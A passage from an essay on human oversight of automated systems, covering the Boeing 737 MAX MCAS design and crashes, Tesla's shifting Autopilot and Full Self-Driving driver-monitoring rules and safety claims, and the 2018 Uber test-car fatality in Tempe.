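The loop ended once the nose came down and the sensor measured a lower angle. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the loop continued until the pilots flipped two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

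On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop the motor from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this cutoff for MCAS because a pilot in a steep turn is already pulling back, which would have switched the software off when it was needed. The change had a real engineering reason, but it took away the pilot's most instinctive way to override the software.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for an Air Force refuelling tanker, the KC-46. According to the House committee, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the control column.

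### From steep turns to slow flight

The first version of MCAS for the 737 MAX was also fairly modest. It activated only at both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, the extra weight that people feel in a tight turn, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed too. On March 30, 2016, the programme's leaders approved a version that could act at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far. The larger movement made sense because a tail surface has less effect at low speed.

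The new version of MCAS could not require a high g-force, because an aircraft slowing down in level flight does not produce one. Without that condition, a single bad angle-of-attack reading could trigger the system. Angle-of-attack sensors stick out into the airstream, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

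In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments, and an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another thought the repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting it could end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Those at a meeting on June 22 concluded that the software did not need to be redesigned to handle a faulty sensor.

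Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques, and that several activations were no worse than one. This is true only if the pilot fully reverses each movement. If a pilot reverses 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, five activations leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as after one uncorrected activation.

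Boeing updated its internal requirements for the larger movement. But JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the certification plans and some documents for the FAA, including the preliminary safety assessment, still did not describe the low-speed function. Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) reported that the panel also found Boeing did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in its certification documents. The change approved in March 2016 therefore probably received less scrutiny than a new system of the same power would have.

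### What Boeing told the FAA and the pilots

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS from the FAA. It says its employees repeatedly identified the system by name, described it as new and told regulators that it had expanded to low speeds. FAA staff also saw the expanded version operate during test flights. The House committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS but objects to how Boeing disclosed it.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing correctly points out that the group kept the name MCAS, but this does not address the concern about how the group described the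 system externally.

Different FAA offices received different information, and nobody seems to have put it together. The agency at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. The next month it rejected a draft of the other, which needed corrections, and left Boeing to approve the corrected version. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on particular certification issues for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

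The pilots learned even less. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if its pilots needed it. About three hours after the leaders' meeting on March 30, 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, describing the system as operating far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

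In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended the omission by saying that a manual should contain only what pilots find useful. That is sensible for a component whose failures pilots never have to handle, but Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on pilots stopping it when it went wrong, so they needed to know how it behaved.

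### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that an unwanted MCAS activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency in which its motor keeps turning. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise that emergency and respond within four seconds. The JATR panel found no studies supporting the four-second figure.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take longer to respond. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure expected to kill people and normally destroy the aircraft. An engineer asked whether to rate the failure as catastrophic on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing kept the lower rating of "hazardous" and repeated the ten-second finding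 in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It had no record of giving those documents to the FAA.

This was one slow response in a simulated high-speed turn that airline pilots would rarely fly, so we cannot infer from it how often crews would fail. But a test pilot working on the MAX should have been better prepared than most, so even one bad result was a good reason to test ordinary airline crews.

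The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had also not examined how crews would respond to MCAS together with all the other warnings that a faulty sensor could set off. A false angle-of-attack reading could shake the control column to warn of a stall and make the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Amid these warnings, the pilots would have had to work out that the stabiliser was the most urgent problem.

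### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Lion Air aircraft received a refurbished sensor in Bali the day before the crash. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut power to the motor.

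The next morning's crew did not have that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots fought to keep the nose up, and the jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) attributed the Lion Air crash to more than the software. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the report. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) groups the causes into design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. A summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes the faulty sensor as the only source of data for an undisclosed system.

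A week after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about unwanted stabiliser movement that did not name MCAS. It described the software four days later. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as the new instructions directed. But with the engines still near take-off power, the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel by hand. The motor then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

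Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of the report. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB agreed about the role of MCAS but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The article adds that pilots had received Boeing's instructions but no formal training on them.

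The NTSB is probably right that a better response could have saved the aircraft. Its view is hard to dismiss as loyalty to an American manufacturer, because it had also criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019. But Boeing's design depended on crews responding well almost every time, and three crews had each reacted differently, none of them as Boeing had assumed.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser, which the FAA (2022) treated as separate safety issues in its review of the changes.

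| | Before the crashes | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Two, and MCAS switches off if they disagree too much |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after each correction | Acts once, until the angle of attack has fallen again |
| Power | Could overpower the control column if it acted repeatedly | Never more than a pilot can counter with the column alone |
| Pilots | No explanation in the manual and no simulator session | An explanation in the manual and a simulator session |

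European regulators concluded that the MAX remains stable without MCAS, so the software can safely switch itself off when its two sensors disagree, even though two readings alone are not enough to tell which sensor is right. The finding also weakens a popular claim that Boeing used MCAS to make an otherwise unsafe aircraft safe to fly.

The redesign restored the pilot's final authority and defined it more precisely than the slogan of 2000 did. A pilot can now overcome MCAS by pulling on the column, without first diagnosing the fault, and engineers can test this in a simulator.

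### Why the software outgrew its review

Habituation explains little of this. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they could not have become used to its warnings or learned to trust it. Weaker hand-flying skills may have made recovery harder, but they did not contribute to Boeing's decision to rely on one sensor.

Vaughan's idea of normalised deviance fits Boeing's engineers somewhat better, because they noticed an anomaly, discussed it and judged it acceptable. But NASA's engineers had years of flights with damaged O-rings to reassure them, whereas Boeing settled the question of repeated activation within days, before the MAX had carried any passengers.

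A series of changes that each looked small, and were reviewed separately under commercial pressure, explains more of what went wrong. The House committee found that Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing's process did not require him to examine the whole system before approving each step.

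The evidence of commercial pressure is also strong. The 2013 notes link the description of MCAS to certification and training, and cost appears in a related record. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived "undue pressure". None of this proves that anyone thought MCAS was deadly and kept quiet. The committee could not determine whether the lack of disclosure was deliberate deception or poor judgment.

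Boeing's managers maintained that they had followed the approved process, and Teal told the committee that the aircraft was safe as designed and certified. An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in Boeing's information but no violations of the rules. This partly defends Boeing, but it is also a serious criticism of the rules, which allowed a manufacturer to expand an automated system's power over the aircraft without a new overall safety review.

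Boeing weakened its commitment to human control when it gave the MCAS software more power without adequate evidence that pilots could stop it. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA should now be much less likely to overlook a larger stabiliser movement approved late in development, if its engineers have the time and independence to study what manufacturers send them.

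## Tesla: from hands on the wheel to eyes off the road

When Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, it told drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a later product that also handles city streets, junctions and turns, still under the driver's supervision.

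The 737 MAX pilots did not know about the software they were supposed to override, whereas Tesla repeatedly gave its drivers their instructions in manuals, in release notes and on the car's screen. But Tesla also uses software updates to set how long a driver can disregard those instructions before a warning appears, and it has repeatedly shortened and lengthened that time. By 2026 the company no longer told owners of newer cars to keep their hands on the wheel, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told one driver that texting was acceptable in some traffic.

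### Hands as a stand-in for attention

Tesla warned the first FSD users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so they must always keep their hands on the wheel, according to a notice quoted by Edmunds. Teslarati reported that Autopilot users had to accept a similar condition before they could switch the system on.

For years Tesla's cars monitored drivers only by measuring force on the steering wheel. A sensor detected the slight resistance of a resting hand as the wheel turned. This is a poor measure of attention. Cristovao notes in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* that the car could prompt an attentive driver whose hands were already on the wheel. It could also miss a driver who held the wheel while reading a phone.

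In Krisher's August 2023 article *Tesla is allowing no-hands driving with Autopilot for longer periods*, Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, said that the first version of Autopilot, in 2015, warned drivers after about three minutes without force on the wheel. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels more than three miles in that time. Tesla later cut the interval to about 30 seconds, but it varied between updates and, in Fisher's words, "always seems to be jumping around".

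A crash in Florida in May 2016 showed how little the early checks achieved. A Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. The NTSB found that he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. That September, Tesla began locking drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored several warnings.

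### Ten years of tightening and loosening

The table compares the main changes in enforcement with Tesla's written instructions at the time.

| Date | Change | Direction | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First warning after about three minutes without force on the wheel | Starting point | Hands on the wheel |
| 2016 | Lockout after several ignored warnings | Tighter | Hands on the wheel |
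| By 2023 | Warning interval cut to about 30 seconds, with variations | Mostly tighter | Hands on the wheel |
| July 2021 | Cabin camera begins to detect inattention | Tighter | Hands on the wheel |
| Late 2021 | FSD suspended after three forced shutdowns | Tighter | Hands on the wheel |
| Mid-2023 | Some cars allow long periods without a wheel prompt | Looser | Hands on the wheel |
| December 2023 | Recall adds warnings and suspensions | Tighter | Hands on the wheel |
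| Mid-2024 | No wheel prompt while the camera sees an attentive driver | Looser | Hands on the wheel |
| 2025 | Camera tolerates more brief glances away | Looser | Hands on the wheel |
| December 2025 | Musk condones texting in some traffic | Looser | No handheld devices |
| By April 2026 | Hands instruction dropped for newer cars | Looser | Stay attentive and ready to take over |
| May 2026 | Reports of drivers looking away for close to a minute | Looser | Stay attentive, no handheld devices |
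| June 2026 | Tesla announces better eye tracking | Possibly tighter | Stay attentive, no handheld devices |

Tesla substantially tightened its checks on drivers in 2021. According to Tom's Guide's *Tesla warning*, the company announced in its July release notes that the camera above the mirror could now detect an inattentive driver and trigger an audible alert. Later that year it began suspending FSD for anyone who, on three trips, had ignored warnings until the system shut down. In the release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, Tesla again told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

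By January 2023, Tesla was planning to let some users of Full Self-Driving (FSD) switch off the reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. OECD's *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature* (2023) classed the plan as a hazard, though it had no report of harm.

That July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, ordered Tesla to explain a setting that let some cars run for long periods without prompting the driver to hold the wheel. The agency asked how many cars had the setting, why Tesla had installed it and how the company had chosen the drivers. It also worried that other owners would try to activate the setting now that they knew it existed. Tesla had made the change for those cars without updating the manual.

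### The recall of 2023

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles parked on the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings, extra checks when a driver used Autopilot off the highway, and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

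When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 that fitted one of three patterns. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Those crashes killed 14 people. The agency had enough detail on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them the hazard was visible for at least five seconds.

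These counts show that many drivers weren't watching the road, which Tesla's checks were supposed to prevent. The counts don't include miles driven, so we can't tell from them whether Autopilot crashes more often than people do.

The recall is the clearest case of Tesla restoring human control after harm, and it took two years of pressure from NHTSA. The agency then immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Crashes had continued in updated cars, and owners could reverse part of the fix.

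In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers monitor drivers better and confine such systems to the roads they were designed for. Krisher reports that the other five responded and Tesla did not. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so Tesla faced no penalty for not responding.

### When the camera replaced the wheel prompt

Around mid-2024, about six months after the recall, Tesla stopped prompting FSD drivers to touch the wheel as long as the cabin camera showed they were paying attention. TechSpot quotes Joe Jefferson, president of two Tesla owners' clubs and an FSD user since 2020, describing the change from periodic steering input to camera monitoring.

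There is a good argument for this change. Fisher considers cameras better than steering sensors at keeping drivers attentive, and most other carmakers already used them. A driver who looks at the road with their hands in their lap is probably safer than one who holds the wheel and looks at a phone. Dropping the wheel prompt would have been justified if Tesla had published tests showing that its camera reliably caught inattention and that drivers with their hands off the wheel could still take over in time.

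But *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual in use in April 2025, still called FSD "a hands-on feature" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The same page said the car would ask the driver to apply force to the wheel if the camera could not clearly see the driver's hands and arms. A driver could therefore take both hands off the wheel and receive no prompt, as long as the camera could see them.

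Tesla then relaxed the camera's checks too. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that a 2025 update made the system less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. The release notes did not mention this, but owners noticed it, and Tesla's head of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed it by calling the update "much needed". He may have been right that the old settings were annoying, and drivers can learn to ignore pointless warnings. Still, the update weakened the defence of the 2024 change, which was that the camera watched drivers more closely than the wheel sensor had.

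### The regulator asks which rule applies

In August 2025 Musk announced that an update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention". Around the same time Tesla introduced messages suggesting that drivers who seemed drowsy turn on FSD. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about both. She pointed out that Tesla's manuals still required hands on the wheel and constant attention. She asked whether the company stood by that position and, if so, how it was consistent with the new messages and Musk's statements. She wanted an answer by September 30.

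Her concern about drowsy drivers seems well founded. FSD could keep a tired driver in the lane for a while, which might prevent some crashes. But that driver would also have to supervise FSD, which requires someone alert.

Tesla doesn't appear to have published a reply. It later removed much of the contradiction by changing the manual. In April 2026, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* for American Model S owners told drivers to "remain attentive" and be ready to take over, without mentioning hands. Tesla used the same wording in a New Zealand manual for the Model Y that July.

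Tesla's August 2026 manual for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020, which rely on steering force to check the driver, still required hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla also suspended drivers of these cars after three "strikeouts", or trips on which they ignored warnings until the system shut down, compared with five for drivers of newer cars. This suggests that Tesla treats the camera as a substitute for the hands rule and did not simply abandon the rule.

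Another change in the same pages is harder to justify on safety grounds. In 2025 Tesla forgave a strikeout after seven days without another, and in 2026 after three and a half. A driver could now ignore the warnings to the point of shutdown every fourth day, about 90 times a year, without ever being suspended. The earlier rule allowed this about every eighth day.

### Permission to text

On December 4, 2025, a Tesla owner wrote on X that he had been on his phone for a long time while using the newest version of FSD, and asked whether he could text and drive. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, contrasted this reply with Tesla's manual, which told drivers not to use handheld devices. Texting while driving is also illegal in nearly every American state.

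InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving* notes that Tesla's website still required active supervision, and that a real move to eyes-off driving would have been an enormous announcement. Musk's reply didn't change the manual or the law, but it showed a large audience that Tesla's chief executive was comfortable with what the manual forbade.

The month before, Musk had told shareholders that he expected to allow texting within a month or two, after Tesla had looked "closely at the safety statistics". Those statistics came from drivers whom the car warned for looking away, so they could not show how safe the same software would be with drivers who were typing. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), made this objection to Rogelberg, saying that earlier safety assessments no longer apply once the driver's role changes.

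The updates of 2026 are harder to interpret. TeslaMagz, a fan site, relayed reports that drivers using a new version could look away for close to a minute in easy conditions, long enough to travel about a mile at 65 miles an hour, though warnings came sooner in heavy traffic. The reports are informal, but they match Musk's remark about surrounding traffic. In June, Tesla announced that it had improved the monitoring system's sensitivity and eye tracking, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7*. Better tracking could mean stricter enforcement, or fewer warnings for drivers whose eyes the camera used to misread.

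Tesla also began showing drivers how far they had gone without intervening, and their longest such streak. The same release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, told drivers to remain attentive. The counter seems a mistake. A driver supervising the system should take over whenever something looks doubtful, but a 400-mile streak gives them a small reason to wait.

### How drivers change over a month

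Researchers at IIHS, which American insurers fund, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have filmed people using driver assistance for weeks at a time. In a trial published in 2021, ten people drove a Volvo S90 that could steer within its lane, and ten drove a Range Rover Evoque that controlled only its speed. After a month with the lane-centring system, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or letting go of the wheel, as they had been at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

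This is automation complacency developing over four weeks. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an effect that large.

Another IIHS study, from 2024, looked at Autopilot's attention warnings. Fourteen people who were new to Autopilot drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In around half of these cases, they already had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually responded in about three seconds by nudging it.

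Over the following weeks, the drivers let fewer warnings escalate, but they also spent more time on other activities and looked away more between warnings. They had learned that the car required only a nudge of the wheel, which is not quite habituation, because they still responded promptly. A camera-based check is harder to pass without looking up, though drivers can presumably learn its limits too, especially if it lets them look away for most of a minute.

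In 2019 MIT researchers reported more reassuring results from 21 Teslas that had covered more than 300,000 miles, over a third of that distance on Autopilot. They examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot disengaged and concluded that drivers had stayed vigilant enough to take over when they needed to. In 2021 another MIT team studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. The drivers looked at the road less, and glanced away for longer at a time, before switching it off than afterwards.

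Both findings can be true. A driver may look away often and still look back in time on almost every occasion, so a study of a few dozen people will probably not include a case where the driver looks back too late. Long glances are still a warning sign, because in an American study of 100 ordinary cars, looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Driver assistance may reduce that danger by steering and braking while the driver looks away, but only for hazards it detects.

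### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's current investigation that is furthest along concerns such hazards. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

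NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA said its new analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and six further incidents that may be related.

These findings bear on how much attention a driver can safely take off the road. A driver watching the road would see the fog or low sun whatever the software did, but one who looks up only when a warning sounds depends on the software to detect when its view is impaired. In these crashes, it did so too late or not at all.

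Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. But a different update that year changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to keep drivers from tuning out a frequent alarm, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a silent yellow message.

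On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Topka asked the company to list every acceptable hand position and activity for a driver using FSD. She also asked for its research on how quickly drivers react and the reasons behind the yellow alert.

The letter includes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, among them his reply about texting. In another, Musk praised a video in which a driver makes espresso, sits with legs crossed away from the pedals and suggests he could take a nap. Topka asked whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the car has. In her questions about hands and activities, she returned to the gap she had raised in 2025, which suggests that the manual's new wording had not resolved it.

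Tesla's answers were due by August 12. In early December the analysis was apparently still open, with no recall announced.

A separate investigation concerns mistakes that even an attentive driver might not catch. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 2025) listed 58 incidents in which cars on FSD allegedly broke traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or entering lanes of oncoming traffic. The incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Several happened at the same junction in Maryland, and Tesla then acted to fix the problem there.

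Some cars reportedly moved into an opposing lane with little notice, and a few stopped at a red light and then drove through it. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers had enough time to intervene. If they did not, monitoring drivers more strictly would not solve the problem, because promised supervision does little good when a mistake happens faster than a person can react.

More deaths have followed. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash that killed a man in New Jersey. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from federal files. Even if the software was engaged, it may not have caused the crash, since the driver may have overridden it or another car may have been at fault. The public can't easily tell, because the federal records of these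 crashes are redacted.

### What Tesla's safety figures compare

Tesla argues that FSD is already much safer than ordinary driving. In early 2026 it claimed on its website that cars using FSD had "7x fewer major and minor collisions", and five times fewer off the highway. Executives have called it ten times safer.

Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to examine these claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Both have long criticized Tesla, but their objections, which draw largely on a Reuters investigation, are specific enough to judge on their merits.

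The most serious problem concerns the definition of a crash. The senators write that Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, and compared them with federal figures for crashes that required a tow, a broader category. If two equally safe fleets each had 20 crashes that required a tow, ten of which also set off an airbag, comparing one fleet's airbag crashes with the other's tow crashes would make the first look twice as safe. Federal data on airbag crashes exist, so Tesla could have avoided the problem.

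Differences in road type can mislead in the same way. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million in cities, and that an assistance system changes neither rate. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on highways, its rate will be 1.2 crashes per million miles. If only 40% of manual miles are on highways, the manual rate will be 2.2. The system would appear to prevent almost half of all crashes only because people used it more on highways.

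Tesla has partly answered this objection by publishing separate figures for highways and other roads. But "other roads" includes both empty suburbs and crowded city centres, and drivers can switch FSD off before difficult stretches.

Drivers and cars differ too. The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Tesla also reports fewer collisions with FSD engaged than in Teslas driven without it, which is a fairer comparison because the cars are alike. The drivers may still differ, and so may the trips on which they choose to use FSD.

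Tesla's data may omit some crashes or attribute them to the wrong driving mode. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within five seconds beforehand, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The longer window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the software, but the shorter one can miss a case in which FSD created a danger, the driver took over, and the car crashed six seconds later. If Tesla counts that crash as manual driving, it lowers FSD's crash count and raises the manual count that FSD is compared with.

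The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports in August 2025. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had since fixed.

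Incomplete data have misled the regulator before. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation and reported that crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag had fallen by almost 40% per mile after Tesla added automatic steering. A consulting firm, Quality Control Systems, sued for the underlying data. The firm reported in 2019 that only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage from before and after the change, and that the crash rate in those cars had risen by 59%. The data were too incomplete to support the agency's figure, and the 59% rise is also unreliable because the cars with complete mileage may have been unusual.

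Tesla's critics can overreach as well. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, including 414 off the highway. Off-highway crashes had risen 186% in a year and highway crashes 160%. Because crashes grew faster than miles, Motorhead concludes that safety declined sharply. That is worth investigating, but part of the rise could reflect better reporting after Tesla fixed its data problem. City streets also made up 42% of FSD miles by October, up from 36% a year earlier, so the overall crash rate would be expected to rise somewhat even if the software had not changed.

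### A fair comparison

A fair test of FSD would compare the same model of car with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road, in similar weather and with similar drivers. It would use one definition of a crash for both groups and count crashes for a fixed time after a driver takes over. Someone outside Tesla would need data on crashes and miles driven, and a way to find crashes that the car's equipment failed to report, perhaps through police or insurance records. The senators want NHTSA to require carmakers to report much of this, including mileage, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. Carmakers don't currently have to report how far their cars have driven.

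Tesla has boasted that its global fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes. At that pace, counting miles driven by hand, the fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 32 hours.

As with supervised test cars, even a perfect comparison would measure the system and its supervisor together. It could support the claim that driving with supervised FSD is safer than driving without it, which may well be true, but it could not justify letting the driver look away. The same limit applies to Tesla's robotaxis, because their early record depended partly on the employees riding in them.

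To find out whether drivers can safely pay less attention, Tesla would have to vary how closely it monitors them. It already releases updates in stages, so it could randomly assign cars to the old or new camera settings and compare how long drivers look away, how quickly they respond when the software makes a mistake, and how often they crash or nearly crash. Deliberately giving some drivers looser supervision would raise ethical concerns, and a careful company would begin on a closed track. But Tesla has already given its customers looser settings, and it has published no such test.

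## Safety operators in self-driving cars: Uber, Waymo and Tesla

A company that puts a safety operator in each test car in effect promises the public that a trained person will catch the software's mistakes. The operator supervises the car much as a Tesla owner does when using Full Self-Driving, but is paid, does it for hours at a time, and may be working with far less finished software.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the safety operator's job at Uber's self-driving division. Operators kept their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. They watched the road and the software, recorded anything unusual on a tablet, and took over in an emergency.

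Safety operators rarely needed to intervene, so they were prone to automation complacency. They also had less time to act than an ordinary driver, who brakes on seeing a pedestrian. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so they first had to judge whether the car would brake by itself.

### Less than six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour.

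| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
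| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training covered them, so the company was relying on its operators to make up for a known gap.

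Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, which was about three-quarters of the braking the car was capable of on that road. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only soften an impact.

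The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had a commercial interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash with a real XC90 and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

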